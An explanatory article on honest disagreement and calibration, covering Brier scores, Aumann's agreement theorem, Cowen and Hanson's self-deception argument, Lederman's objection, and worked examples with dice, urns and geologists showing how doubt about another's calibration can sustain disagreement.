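# Honest disagreement between people, or people and AI systems, who cannot judge each other's calibration

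## Calibration, and the theorem that rational people cannot agree to disagree

A disagreement is honest when both parties say what they believe and try to believe what is true. For example, two doctors may give different odds of a tumour after looking at the same scan, or a person and an AI system may each be highly confident in different answers to the same question. Such disagreements often persist after both sides explain themselves, and one possible explanation is that neither can tell how much to trust the other's confidence. When a doctor says she is 90% sure, she may be right nine times in ten or only six. Her colleague usually has no record of how often she is right, and quite possibly neither does she.

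Economists and philosophers dispute whether reasonable people's inability to judge each other's calibration is enough to explain their lasting disagreements. Much of the dispute goes back to a 1976 theorem that, under some assumptions, reasonable people cannot knowingly disagree. The theorem is about probabilities, so this section explains those first.

### Degrees of belief

In this literature, a probability is a degree of belief. Someone who assigns a 75% probability to rain tomorrow thinks rain is three times as likely as no rain. A person's prior is the set of probabilities they would assign before considering the evidence in question. Suppose a factory makes equal numbers of two kinds of bent coin, one that lands heads 90% of the time and one that lands tails 90% of the time. Someone who picks up a coin from this factory has a prior of 50% that it is the kind that favors heads.

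Updating means revising a probability in light of evidence. The correct way to do it, given by Bayes' rule, is to multiply the odds on a claim by how many times more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. If the coin lands heads, which is nine times more likely if it is heads-heavy than if it is not, the odds that it is heads-heavy go from 1:1 to 9:1, or 90%. A second heads takes them to 81:1, a little under 99%.

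The log-odds of a claim are the logarithm of its odds, and they turn this multiplication into addition. With logarithms to base 2, the coin-holder starts at 0, and each heads adds about 3.2. The two tosses count equally in log-odds, even though the first raises the probability by forty percentage points and the second by only nine. So a person who says 99% where they might have said 90% is claiming roughly twice as much evidence.

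### Two weather forecasters

A person is calibrated if their stated confidence matches how often they are right. For example, about 80% of the claims they make with 80% confidence turn out to be true. Calibration is valuable but limited, as an example with two hypothetical forecasters can show.

Nora and Omar forecast rain in a town where it rains on half the days. Nora says 50% every morning. Omar says 90% on half the mornings and 10% on the rest, and it rains on 90% of the first group of days and 10% of the second. Both are perfectly calibrated, yet they disagree by 40 percentage points every day. Omar's forecasts also have resolution, which Nora's lack. They separate rainy days from dry ones, so a farmer can use them to decide when to cut hay.

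If Nora and Omar both know both records, the disagreement disappears. Nora should adopt Omar's number, because it rains nine times in ten when he says 90%, and Omar should ignore hers, because she would have said 50% whatever the sky looked like. Without the records, Nora can tell that Omar is very confident but not whether his confidence is justified.

The Brier score combines both qualities in one number. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for rain, 0 for no rain), averaged over all the days, and lower is better. Nora scores 0.25 every day. Omar scores 0.01 on the nine days in ten when the outcome he thinks more likely happens and 0.81 on the tenth, for an average of 0.09.

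As Foster and Hart explain in *Calibeating* (2022), the Brier score is the sum of a calibration score and a refinement score. To compute them, sort the days into bins by the probability the forecaster stated. If a bin with stated probability p holds a share w of the days, and it rains on a fraction f of them, then

Brier score = sum of w(p − f)² + sum of w·f(1 − f), over all bins.

The left-hand sum is the calibration score, the average squared gap between the forecaster's stated probability and how often it then rained. The right-hand sum is the refinement score, which measures how mixed the bins are and falls as resolution rises. A bin where it rains on half the days contributes the most, and a bin where it always rains contributes nothing.

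Petra sorts the days exactly as Omar does but says 99% and 1% where he says 90% and 10%. Her probabilities are too extreme, which is called overconfidence and is the most familiar kind of miscalibration.

| Forecaster | Says | Calibration score | Refinement score | Brier score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nora | 50% | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Omar | 90% or 10% | 0 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Petra | 99% or 1% | 0.0081 | 0.09 | 0.0981 |

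Petra is badly calibrated but easily beats Nora. This is why Foster and Hart want to judge forecasters by the Brier score and not by calibration, which a forecaster can always bring arbitrarily close to perfect. Nora had to know how often it rains in her town to be calibrated, but randomised forecasting rules can achieve calibration without any knowledge of what generates the weather, according to *Calibeating Made Simple* (2026).

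Petra's miscalibration is also easy to correct for anyone who knows about it. A listener who has seen her record can read her 99% as 90% and learn as much as Omar could have told them. Foster and Hart's "calibeating" procedure makes this kind of correction as the forecasts come in, improving their calibration while keeping the expertise. No such correction can help with Nora's forecasts, because they contain no expertise to recover. In log-odds, Petra's numbers are about twice Omar's, as if she had counted every piece of evidence twice. But a stranger who hears a single "90%" or "99%" from one of them can't know whether to take it at face value or halve its log-odds, and telling the two apart by their results takes a long run of scored forecasts.

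*Calibeating Made Simple* uses "reliability" to mean only the calibration part of the score. In the broader sense that matters to a listener, reliability is how much a person's reports should change the listener's beliefs, which depends on both calibration and resolution.

### Aumann's theorem

Nora and Omar could settle their disagreement by looking at the records. The mathematician Robert Aumann found conditions under which two people must agree after looking only at each other's opinions. In *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976), he proved that if two people have the same prior, and what each now believes about an event is common knowledge between them, then they believe the same thing about it.

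- There is a common prior: given the same information, the two would hold the same probabilities.
- The two opinions are common knowledge: both people know them, both know that both know them, and so on without end.
- Both people have updated correctly on whatever they have learned.

Common knowledge requires more than everyone knowing the same fact. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Common Knowledge* (2001) describes a class in which every student knows that the instructor will be late, though each may think that she alone knows it. When one student says aloud that the instructor will be late again, no student learns anything new about him, but the fact becomes common knowledge.

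As the philosopher Harvey Lederman points out in *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree*, Aumann's proof requires two people to share a prior and update on it properly, and also to have common knowledge of which prior they share and that each of them updates on it properly.

People tend to find the theorem hard to believe at first because it doesn't require Ann to know the evidence or arguments behind Bob's opinion. In a passage that Econlib reprints, the economists Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson call another person's opinion a powerful summary of everything that person knows, and they use the theorem to question whether disagreement is ever honest.

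### A conversation in numbers

Somebody rolls a fair die behind a screen, and the question is whether it shows either a 3 or a 4. Ann gets a hint that tells her only whether the roll is low (1, 2 or 3) or high (4, 5 or 6). Bob's hint tells him only whether it is 1 to 4 or 5 to 6. Each knows what kind of hint the other got. Each kind of hint divides the possible rolls into groups, and the person who gets it cannot tell apart the rolls within a group. Economists call such a division an information partition.

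Say the die shows a 1. Ann knows that the roll is low, and one of her three remaining cases is a 3 or a 4, so her probability is 1/3. Two of Bob's four remaining cases are a 3 or a 4, so his is 1/2. They share a prior and have both updated correctly, yet they disagree. Each also knows the other's probability, since any low roll puts Bob at 1/2, and Ann is at 1/3 whether the roll is low or high. Aumann's theorem still allows the disagreement, because Bob's probability is not common knowledge. As far as Bob knows, the roll could be a 4, in which case Ann would have seen "high" and could not tell whether he was at 1/2 or at 0. Now suppose they take turns announcing only their current probabilities.

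1. Ann says 1/3. She would have said 1/3 with a high roll too, so Bob learns nothing.
2. Bob says 1/2. With a 5 or 6 he would have said 0, so it is now common knowledge that the roll is between 1 and 4. Ann knew that already. If her hint had been "high", though, she would now be certain of a 4.
3. Ann says 1/3 again. It is the same number as before, yet this time Bob does learn something: Ann is not certain, so her hint was not "high", so the roll is not a 4.
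4. Bob, who now has 1, 2 and 3 left, says 1/3.

The other rolls work out the same way.

| Roll | Ann | Bob | Ann | Bob |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1, 2 or 3 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 4 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 or 6 | 1/3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

(If the roll is a 3, the two settle on 1/3 for something that is in fact true. The theorem is about agreement, and two people can agree and be unlucky.)

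The die also helps explain the theorem's short proof, which *Common Knowledge and Aumann's Agreement Theorem* (Aaronson, 2015) presents for high-school students. We can find what is common knowledge by following the chain of what each person thinks the other might think. Before anyone speaks, Ann, who has seen "low", must allow that the roll is a 3. If it were a 3, Bob would have to allow that it might be a 4. If it were a 4, Ann would have to allow that it might be a 6. The chain reaches every number on the die, so Ann and Bob have common knowledge only that the roll is a number from 1 to 6.

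Let S be the set of possibilities that such a chain reaches. If Ann's opinion is common knowledge, she must hold it in every one of her groups inside S, since otherwise Bob, or Bob as Ann imagines him, would be in doubt about it. If the probability is, say, 1/3 in each of those groups, it is also 1/3 over all of S. The same reasoning applies to Bob, whose groups fill the same S, so both opinions equal the probability over S and therefore each other. At the start of the conversation, S was the whole die, and Ann and Bob could disagree because Bob's opinion varied across it (1/2 in one group, 0 in the other). By the end, S had shrunk to 1, 2 and 3.

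This turn-by-turn exchange is the procedure in *We Can't Disagree Forever* (Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, 1982), which proved that with a common prior and finitely many possibilities, the exchange always ends in agreement. Aaronson explains that as long as the two differ, one person's announcement must split one of the other's groups, as Ann's second "1/3" split off the 4 for Bob. The groups never merge again, because ideal reasoners forget nothing, and finitely many possibilities allow only finitely many splits.

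Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis showed that, for any chosen number of rounds, they could construct a case in which two people keep repeating the same conflicting opinions and then suddenly agree at the last step. Four decades later, *Rational Dialogues* (Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, 2023) proved that any finite transcript of alternating opinions could be the opening of a perfectly rational exchange, unless one party announces complete certainty and the other fails to agree at once. The proof constructs a set of hints to fit each transcript, and some of those sets are very contrived, so the result doesn't make stubborn-looking arguments likely to be rational. It does mean that an onlooker who has only the record of who said what cannot prove that either party reasoned badly.

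### What the agreement consists of

Each person treats the other's opinion as evidence about what the other has seen, so they can end up with an opinion that isn't a compromise between the two they started with. A later review of *We Can't Disagree Forever* gives an example that uses the bent coin from earlier. The coin is tossed twice. Abigail and Benjamin each see one toss, picked at random, and neither knows whether they saw the same one. Both see heads, so both are at 90%. When Abigail says "90%", Benjamin learns that she saw heads too. There is an even chance that hers was a different toss, so he moves up to about 94%. (His odds of 9:1 are multiplied by 0.95/0.55.) Both end at about 94%, higher than either began.

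People can agree on a number that falls short of what their pooled evidence would support. If the two people in the example had told each other which toss they saw, they would have ended at 90% if it was the same toss and nearly 99% if it wasn't. In the starkest case in the review, two people each roll a die in private and consider whether the results match. Both say the probability is 1/6, and this is common knowledge, so they fully agree, even though they could settle the question by telling each other what they rolled. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis showed that such cases are rare, in that for almost every choice of prior, one exchange of exact probabilities takes ideal reasoners to the same place as sharing all their evidence. In the dice case, a slight bias in the dice is enough, because each result then leads to a different probability of a match, and stating that probability reveals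 the result. A person would need remarkable powers of inference to work out the result this way.

Aaronson adds, in *The Complexity of Agreement*, that the conversation need not be long. However much each of them knows, the two need at most 1/(δε²) announcements to come within ε of each other with probability at least 1 − δ, as judged by their shared prior. For example, they need at most 64 announcements to come within 25 percentage points of each other with probability three quarters.

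Real arguments look nothing like this. In Aaronson's example, Bob puts the chance of useful quantum computers by 2050 at 5%, and Alice tells him she puts it at 90%. If they share a prior and reason correctly, Alice should expect Bob to move, on average, all the way to 90%. He might end up a little above or below that, depending on what else he knows, but Alice should not be able to predict which. Most people would guess that he moves only to 10% or 15%, out of politeness to a friend, and anyone who has argued about politics can predict very well which side of their own view the other person will end up on.

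### What the theorem takes for granted

Some assumption must therefore fail in real disagreements. The obvious explanation, that people don't know what lies behind each other's opinions, is not enough if taken literally. Aaronson considers the objection that Ann and Bob could make nothing of each other's announcements unless each knew what kinds of hint the other might have had. The standard reply is to count the kinds of hint among the facts the two are uncertain about, so that the common prior covers them as well. Benjamin had no idea which toss Abigail saw, but they still reached agreement because they shared a prior about that too.

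Doubt about how the other person *handles* evidence is harder to account for. In the die example, Bob concluded from Ann's second "1/3" that the roll was not a 4, because with a high roll she would have used his announcement to become certain. But if he thinks there is an even chance that Ann repeats her first number whatever anybody tells her, her second "1/3" is weaker evidence against a 4. The rolls 1, 2 and 3 keep their full weight, the 4 keeps half of its weight, and his probability for "3 or 4" is 1.5/3.5, or about 43%.

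Ann in fact updates flawlessly. She stays at 33% and Bob stays at 43%, and repeating "1/3" doesn't move him, because a stubborn Ann would repeat it just as often. Neither has lied or miscalculated, and they began with the same view of the die. The missing condition is the one Lederman made explicit, that each person's correct updating be common knowledge. Hardly anyone can claim to meet that condition with a colleague or a machine, and most people would be rash to claim even that they themselves update correctly. What happens to a disagreement, and what should each side believe, when neither knows how reliable the other's opinions are?

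## The view that lasting disagreement shows self-deception

In *Are Disagreements Honest?*, Cowen and Hanson (2004) answer that doubts about each other's reliability should make little difference. Two people who want the truth can treat who is more reliable as one more uncertain question, pool what they know about it, and still agree. If they go on disagreeing, at least one of them probably wants something besides the truth, and Cowen and Hanson think people usually hide this from themselves.

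### John and Mary

John and Mary hear a noise, look out of different windows and see the same car speeding away. John thinks it was an old tan Ford, and Mary thinks it was a newer brown Chevy. There may have been a shooting, so they want to get it right. When John tells Mary what he saw, she should treat it as evidence, because either first impression could be wrong. Hers isn't more likely to be correct just because it is hers.

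If Mary has perfect eyesight and John is short-sighted, both should trust her impression more than his. Suppose he thinks a car was six years old and she thinks it was three. If both give her impression two thirds of the weight, both will estimate four years.

They may not know whose eyesight is better. Cowen and Hanson call this "just another topic" for the two to discuss, using any relevant evidence, such as who wears glasses. If they find nothing that favours either of them, they should weigh the impressions equally and both say four and a half, because not knowing who is more reliable gives John no reason to favour his own impression.

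### Predicting which way the other will differ

In real conversations, though, Mary can usually predict whether John's next estimate will be above or below her own, like Alice in the argument about quantum computers. *Disagreement is unpredictable* (Hanson, 2002) proves that when two rational people share a common prior, neither can ever publicly say in which direction the other's future estimate will differ from their own current one.

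The die example from the last section shows why the word "publicly" matters. Ann had seen that the roll was low, so she knew that Bob put the chance of a 3 or a 4 at 1/2, above her own 1/3. She could privately foresee the direction of their disagreement. But suppose she tells Bob that she expects his next estimate to be higher than hers. If she had seen a high roll, she would have expected his estimate to be lower (1/6 on average), so Bob can infer that the roll is low. His next estimate is therefore 1/3, the same as hers, and her prediction is false.

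Hanson's proof starts from what is common knowledge between the two, which here is only that the roll is between 1 and 6. Averaged over those possibilities, Ann's estimate, Bob's estimate and Ann's expectation of Bob's estimate all equal the prior probability of a 3 or a 4. So the gap between Ann's expectation of Bob's estimate and her own estimate must average zero. It is +1/6 when the roll is low and −1/6 when it is high. If it were common knowledge that the gap was never negative, it would have to be zero for every roll, because numbers that are never negative can only average zero if all of them are zero.

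Many agreement theorems describe the end of a conversation, when nobody has anything left to learn. Hanson's theorem holds at any point during the conversation, even if both people keep getting new private information. This makes it easier to test against real behaviour, though he warns that doing so is still far from easy. Cowen and Hanson report that people fail the test both in ordinary life and in the laboratory.

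### People who only roughly fit the theorem

Nobody meets the conditions of Aumann's theorem exactly, so the argument needs results about people who come close. Dov Monderer and Dov Samet proved one such result in 1989 by replacing common knowledge with common belief, which lets John and Mary be confident, without being certain, of the things they are mutually aware of. The higher this confidence is, the closer their two opinions must be.

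This allows for some doubt about whether John is honest, whether Mary heard him correctly, and whether they mean the same thing by their words. Mary's estimate is an average of what she would think if one of these had gone wrong and what she would think if none had, weighted by how likely she finds each case. Suppose she would move to 4.5 years if she were sure of John, and stay at 3 if she knew he was joking. If she thinks there is a 5% chance that he is joking, her estimate is about 4.4 years.

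The same reasoning applies to Bob's doubts about Ann at the end of the last section. He finished at 43% and she at 33% because he thought there was an even chance that she was just repeating her first number. If he had put that chance at 5%, he would have finished at about 34%. So doubt about how the other person reasons can explain a large disagreement only if the doubt is large, but people often have large doubts about each other's reasoning. Few people would say there is only a 5% chance that a colleague they are arguing with is overconfident.

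Cowen and Hanson compare someone who is biased and knows it to a company with many irrational employees and a truth-seeking chief executive who controls its official statements. She treats her employees' reports as data and tries to correct for their biases. Her corrections will often be wrong, but two companies with such executives, each aware of what the other is like, would not knowingly issue conflicting statements. Similarly, a person could have a "rational core" that suspects the rest of the mind of bias. If John and Mary both had such a core and both knew this, their biases would not keep them in disagreement.

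People also lack the time and brainpower to work out everything their evidence implies. Their conclusions depend on their assumptions, their style of analysis and what they happen to have been thinking about. Cowen and Hanson see this as another reason to listen to others. If John doesn't know which frame of mind is most reliable, he should average over as many as he can, including the one behind Mary's opinion.

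Hanson made this precise in a 2003 paper about "Bayesian wannabes", people who can't compute the ideal estimate but want to get as close to it as possible. Some quantities, such as a distant digit of pi, have the same value in every possible world, so private information doesn't help anyone estimate them. Hanson showed that if two wannabes who make a few simple calculations agree to disagree about the car, or any other matter of fact, they must also be prepared to agree to disagree about a quantity of this kind.

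### The belief that one reasons better

Cowen and Hanson doubt that people who disagree are insincere, because most people have the strong impression that they believe their own side of an argument. Ignorance of the theory doesn't fully explain disagreement either, since people who have heard of it still disagree, even with each other. The remaining assumption is that people share a common prior. The results above do depend on it, because people with different priors can disagree forever.

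People can't be born with opinions on everything they will later argue about, since there are far more possible topics than bits in human DNA. But they could be born with a single belief, held without evidence, that they reason better than other people, which Cowen and Hanson call a self-favouring prior. Someone's first view of a topic depends on chance factors, such as their mood or how somebody framed the question, and a self-favouring prior then leads them to trust that view over other people's equally accidental ones. One inborn belief could therefore produce any number of unrelated disagreements.

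There is some evidence that people think like this. In a survey that the psychologist Thomas Gilovich cites, 94% of university professors thought they were better at their jobs than their average colleague. Almost half of the sociologists in a survey by Frank Westie expected to become one of the top ten leaders in their field. Cowen and Hanson add that people often dismiss an opponent as less able, yet don't usually defer to opponents who are demonstrably more able. In *In bias, meta is max*, Hanson (2008) quotes a review in the journal *Science*, according to which people exaggerate the influence of bias on others' judgements and deny it in their own. So learning about biases can make someone more stubborn, since it gives them a new way to explain why the other side is wrong.

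Is there anything irrational about a self-favouring prior? Suppose John thinks, before he has any evidence, that there is a 70% chance that he reasons better than Mary, and Mary thinks the same about herself. John admits that if he had been Mary, he would have favoured Mary. So on the question of which of the two reasons better, his answer depends on which of them he is. But John's and Mary's intelligence, education and experience are the same facts whoever is considering them, and someone who knew enough of those facts would not expect to predict the winner of an argument any better by learning "and I am John". Cowen and Hanson call this principle indexical independence, and self-favouring priors violate it. (A man with amnesia who remembers only that he is very clever would learn something about John by finding out that he is John. Priors, however, are supposed to come before any such memory.)

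John should also think about how he got his prior. If a memory error changed a belief he had held for years, he would probably want to change it back. Why should he be any happier with a belief that came from an equally arbitrary process before he was old enough to notice?

Hanson formalised this idea with "pre-priors", which describe what a person would believe about which priors each person might receive. Mary's actual prior should be what she gets by updating her pre-prior on the fact that she received this one. If she thinks she and John were just as likely to have received each other's priors, the two priors should be the same. The priors should also agree on a particular question, such as the car's age, if Mary and John believe that the answer had nothing to do with their chances of receiving each prior. Genetics seems to fit this description. Siblings have almost the same chance of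 inheriting any particular DNA, and that chance is related to very little else.

Some theorists reject constraints of this kind and regard a prior as something like a taste, which can be unusual but not mistaken. But evidence rarely settles a question completely, so a person who allows every prior has to allow almost every belief. Cowen and Hanson ask whether people live up to their own standards, and don't claim to have settled which priors are rational.

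### Dishonesty and self-deception

Cowen and Hanson call a disagreement dishonest if it exists mainly because the people in it systematically violate standards of rationality that they profess and hold others to. They infer those standards from what people criticise. For example, people complain about a school administrator who favours his own son for an award, or a manager who picks himself to give the big sales presentation. They usually object that the manager sincerely believes he is the best person for the job without good reason, not that he is lying. If people object to self-favouring beliefs in others but rely on such beliefs in their own arguments, their disagreements are dishonest in this sense, even though they sincerely believe what they say.

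A person who deceives himself holds a belief because he wants to, and avoids the evidence he has against it. In Cowen and Hanson's account, self-deception explains how people can break their own standards without noticing. If someone asks John why he thinks so highly of his judgement, he will mention a project that went well. He won't mention his prior, and he may not know he has one. Not knowing also benefits him, just as a salesman is more persuasive if he thinks he likes the product for its features and not because he sells it.

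Dishonesty and self-deception can each occur without the other. A man who admits that he favours himself but still criticises others for doing so is dishonest by this definition, but he has not deceived himself. If he stopped criticising others, he would no longer be dishonest, and Cowen and Hanson say that people willing to do this need not worry about their conclusion. Someone who overrates his accuracy because nobody has told him how often he is wrong has made an ordinary mistake.

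The surveys of professors and sociologists show that many people overrate themselves, but they can't show whether people do this because they want to or because they have had poor feedback. This is a problem for the argument because much of the case for hidden miscalibration depends on that difference. Cowen and Hanson's best evidence for a motive is that academics who accept the theory, and so can't claim ignorance of it, still choose to disagree. Cowen and Hanson take this as a sign that most people fundamentally accept not being truth-seekers. Several academics told them that trying to disagree less would feel dishonest or destroy their identity. But Cowen and Hanson gathered these remarks through informal queries, and they present their conclusion as a working hypothesis.

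Cowen and Hanson also try to estimate how rare the exceptions are. They call a person meta-rational if he seeks the truth honestly, acts as if he understands the theory of disagreement, and has no self-favouring prior. If a fraction f of N people are meta-rational and each person has C long conversations with random others, then about f²CN/2 pairs of meta-rational people should find each other and stop having dishonest disagreements. With two billion people, a hundred conversations each and one meta-rational person in ten thousand, that gives about a thousand pairs. They know of none, except perhaps in cult-like relationships where the agreement has a more obvious cause.

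The calculation assumes that meta-rational people can recognise each other. Cowen and Hanson think they should be able to, because their opinions would move unpredictably in conversation, unlike everyone else's. But if they are harder to recognise than that, there could be many more of them who go on disagreeing because they can't tell whether the other person is meta-rational.

### An experiment with urns

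Laboratory experiments can remove many of the usual reasons for disagreement. In *Diverging Opinions*, Andreoni and Mylovanov (2012) had 48 students, in eight groups of six, bet on the contents of urns. The experimenters picked one of four urns at random, and the students bet on whether that urn belonged to Group 1 or Group 2.

| Urn | Red and green compartment | White and black compartment | Group |
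| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1 red, 3 green | 3 white, 1 black | 1 |
| B | 3 red, 1 green | 1 white, 3 black | 1 |
| C | 1 red, 3 green | 1 white, 3 black | 2 |
| D | 3 red, 1 green | 3 white, 1 black | 2 |

Each student first saw one private draw from the red and green compartment. A red ball on its own is useless for the bet, because it favors B and D, which are in different groups. Everyone then saw the same fourteen draws. In half of the 24 sets, these came only from the white and black compartment, which gave students with different private balls a good reason to diverge in their estimates. After a long run of mostly black balls, someone who had seen red should give Group 1 about a 75% chance, and someone who had seen green should give it about 25%.

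The students could place up to nine bets on each group after every draw. A winning bet earned ten points. Students spent one point on their first bet on a group, two on the next, and so on, so their best strategy was to place a number of bets equal to about ten times the probability they gave that group. After the last draw, the experimenters showed everyone the total bets placed on each group by all six students and let them bet a final time. If all six had bet rationally, and this had been common knowledge, they would have learned enough from the totals about each other's private draws to end any disagreement.

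They still disagreed in 9 of the 24 sets. Misleading totals don't explain this, because the majority of bets had picked the right group in 21 sets. Andreoni and Mylovanov then estimated how strongly each student's final bets followed their own earlier bets and those of the other five. Each earlier bet should have counted equally, whoever made it, but the estimated weight was 0.039 for students' own bets and 0.015 for other people's.

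Most of this came from about a fifth of the students, who had made the mistake of clearly favouring one group after seeing only their private ball. They gave their own bets a weight of 0.074 and other people's 0.007. Students who had bet correctly at the start gave weights of 0.028 and 0.019, a difference that was not statistically significant. In the sets where the public draws came from both compartments, and so supplied the missing information directly, disagreement faded as the draws went on. These students seem to have distrusted information that reached them through someone else's decisions.

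This result supports part of what Cowen and Hanson say. The students had the same prior by design, nobody's politics or reputation was at stake, and they still favoured themselves. The result is much weaker evidence of self-deception. About one student in five bet badly, so a sensible student had some reason to discount the totals, and the students who started correctly discounted them only modestly, if at all. Those who discounted them heavily had misunderstood the urns, so they may also have failed to see what they could learn from other people's bets.

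Andreoni and Mylovanov themselves blame lasting disagreement on excessive scepticism about other people's decision-making. As with Ann and Bob, such doubts can stop two people from agreeing even if both are perfectly rational.

### Lederman's objection

Lederman turns this kind of doubt into an objection to the way people use Aumann's theorem. Cowen and Hanson infer from lasting disagreement that people have different priors, and from this that their priors favour themselves. Lederman shows that the first inference can fail, because people can share a prior, update on it correctly and have common knowledge of each other's opinions, and still disagree.

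One of his examples is equivalent to rolling a fair die. The question is whether the roll is a 1 or a 6. Arnheim learns whether it is 1 to 3 or 4 to 6, so he says the probability is 1/3 either way. Diotima learns whether it is 1 or 2, or 3 to 6. If it is 1 or 2, she correctly says 1/2. If it is 3 to 6, she should say 1/4, but she would mistakenly say 1/2 again.

If the roll is a 1, neither Diotima nor Arnheim has made a mistake. Each would have stated the same opinion whatever the roll, so their opinions are common knowledge, but neither learns anything from the other, and they stay at 1/3 and 1/2. The only problem is that Diotima *would* have reasoned badly if the die had landed differently, and Arnheim can't rule out that it did.

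Lederman finds that Aumann's proof needs the two people to have common knowledge that they share a prior, that they update correctly, that they know what they know, and that everything they update on is true. Relaxing any one of these four assumptions is enough to allow disagreement. In another of his examples, two people have common knowledge that they share a prior but not of which prior it is, and they end up with probabilities of 2/3 and 1/2. In perhaps the most natural case, a person he calls Yes is certain of something true, while a person he calls Maybe is not certain of it and thinks Yes might be mistaken. They disagree, though neither believes anything false.

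Lederman's examples are scientists who have debated a theory for decades and jurors at the end of a long trial. These people know each other's opinions about as well as anyone can, and he thinks they can still disagree without being irrational. If he is right, their disagreement doesn't show that they have different priors, let alone that any of them has a flattering view of himself.

Cowen and Hanson have a partial reply. They never claimed that the theorem applies to people who know nothing about each other's reasoning, and their version requires John and Mary to be mutually aware of having rational cores. They could add that people who doubt each other's reasoning should also doubt their own. In Lederman's die example, Diotima has reasoned correctly and has no reason to doubt it, but real people can't check their own reasoning so easily. A juror who thinks that eleven others may have misjudged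 the evidence should consider whether she has misjudged it herself, and if she only ever doubts the other eleven, the charge of self-favouring is hard to avoid. But this charge applies only to some jurors, and making it requires knowing how they reached their opinions, not just that they still disagree.

### Hanson's later position

Hanson himself later became more willing to allow disagreement. In *On Disagreement, Again*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he takes what he calls a mixed intermediate position. (The post dates from late 2021 at the earliest, since he refers in it to advice he gave fifteen years before, and the blog began in November 2006.)

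Hanson still thinks that most people disagree too readily. If someone finds more biases in an opponent than in themselves, that is weak evidence that the opponent is more biased, because they would find roughly the same thing if both were equally biased in different ways. Passing more tests of intelligence and knowledge doesn't help much either if they chose the tests. Hanson thinks a better check is whether they reliably defer to people who do better on those same tests. If they don't, they are probably stubborn and would be right more often if they listened more.

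But some disagreements seem perfectly reasonable. If somebody paints words on a rock so that it seems to hold a thoughtful opinion, nobody should give that opinion any weight. Hanson's wife sometimes wakes him to say he is snoring, and he denies it, half asleep. She can be confident she is right because she is awake and heard him, even though dreamers usually think they are awake too. His most controversial example is religion. He thinks he can reject the evidence for God that many believers find in their feelings and the course of their lives, because social pressure rewards the belief and discourages them from examining it.

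He concludes from these cases that people may disagree with an apparent consensus among others of similar expertise only if they can identify a particularly strong way in which the topic distorts most people's thinking. A few weak clues, or a general suspicion that the others are wrong somehow, are not enough. He also warns against collecting unpopular opinions. Social pressure usually distorts the consensus only modestly, so it justifies only modest disagreement. For example, the idea that some UFOs are alien craft may deserve a higher probability than respectable opinion gives it and still be unlikely.

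He is more lenient towards a specialist who knows nearly as much about a topic as anyone alive but has no credentials. If an insight in the field would bring neither money nor status, others could have had it before without anyone noticing, so the specialist can feel freer to disagree. Even then, the specialist should respect base rates and test their own views as quickly and as hard as they can.

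The rule works well for the snorer, who will presumably accept in the morning that his wife was right. It is harder to apply to religion, where no such check is available and each side can name a bias in the other. Hanson says that believers want the approval of the people around them, and that some people embrace unpopular ideas because they like to see themselves as courageous freethinkers. A believer could say the latter about him. Each could be sincerely convinced that the other's thinking is broken, and neither has a scored record of how often such convictions turn out to be right.

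## The view that hidden miscalibration is enough

When neither side has a record of scored predictions, hidden miscalibration may be enough to explain their disagreement, without any self-deception. On this view, two people can mean what they say, reason carefully from what they know, and still never agree.

### Anna and Ben

Anna and Ben are geologists advising a village on where to dig a well. Half the wells in the area strike water, so both start at 50%. Anna studies rock samples from the site and arrives at 90%. Ben studies an electrical survey of the ground and arrives at 10%. Their evidence is independent in the sense that someone who already knew whether there was water could learn nothing more about Ben's survey from Anna's samples.

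*Aumann-agreement is common* explains that two people who start from the same log-odds x and see independent evidence worth y and z should both end up at x + y + z once they pool it. In natural logarithms, 90% is +2.2 and 10% is −2.2. So if Anna and Ben took both figures at face value, they would add them, get 0, and agree on 50%.

But Anna suspects that Ben counts his evidence twice, as Petra did with the weather. She therefore halves his log-odds, reading his 10% as 25%, and takes her own figure at face value. Ben suspects the same of Anna, so he halves her log-odds and takes his own figure at face value.

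- Anna: 2.2 − 1.1 = 1.1, or 75%
- Ben: −2.2 + 1.1 = −1.1, or 25%

Their estimates are now closer together, but they will not get any closer. If each knows what weight the other is using, Anna can work out Ben's new answer before he says it, so when he says "25%", she learns nothing about the ground and has no reason to change her estimate. In the exchanges that Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis studied, later announcements could still reveal something new, but Anna and Ben revealed everything they had in the first round. Anna can even correctly announce that Ben's next estimate will be lower than hers.

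Whether she is right about the water depends on facts that neither of them knows.

| Who overstates their evidence by a factor of two | What the evidence really supports |
| --- | --- |
| Neither | 50% |
| Only Ben | 75% |
| Only Anna | 25% |
| Both | 50% |

If only Ben is overconfident, Anna's 75% is right. If both are overconfident, the right answer is 50% and both are wrong. Anna can't tell these cases apart, because in each she has examined some rock, found what looks like strong evidence, and heard a different answer from a colleague she doesn't fully trust. Ben's situation looks the same to him.

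The example is only an illustration, since nobody knows that a colleague's log-odds deserve exactly half weight. More realistically, Anna might think Ben is equally likely to be calibrated or to overstate his evidence by a factor of two. She then has to weight each possibility by how well it explains what he said, and average over the two.

Suppose Ben only ever says 90% or 10%. Anna is 90% sure of water, so she expects to hear "10%" from a calibrated Ben 18% of the time and from an overconfident Ben 30% of the time. Hearing it raises her probability that he is overconfident from 50% to 62.5%. She should be 75% sure of water if he is overconfident and 50% sure if he is calibrated, which gives a weighted average of about 66%. Ben, reasoning in the same way, ends at about 34%. Averaging has narrowed the gap, but they are still 31 points apart.

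### Doubts about the other person's rationality

In that calculation, the disagreement itself lowered Anna's opinion of Ben. This effect can be much larger when people are surer of themselves. In an example from *Aumann's Agreement Revisited*, a forum post, A and B each consult a private oracle about a coin toss, and each oracle is right 99% of the time. A's oracle indicates heads and B's indicates tails, so if A and B trusted each other completely, they would both move to 50%.

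But A thinks there is a 20% chance that B is irrational about this subject and would say "99% tails" whatever his oracle showed. When B says "99% tails", A has four cases to compare. The table gives A's prior probability that each case holds and B says this.

| | The coin landed heads | The coin landed tails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| B is rational | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| B is irrational | 19.8% | 0.2% |

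The four cases add up to 21.6%, and B is irrational in 20 of those points. So A's probability that B is irrational rises from 20% to about 93%, while A's probability of being wrong about the coin rises only from 1% to 4.6%. B reasons about A in the same way. Both end up about 95% sure of opposite answers, and each thinks the other is almost certainly irrational about this coin.

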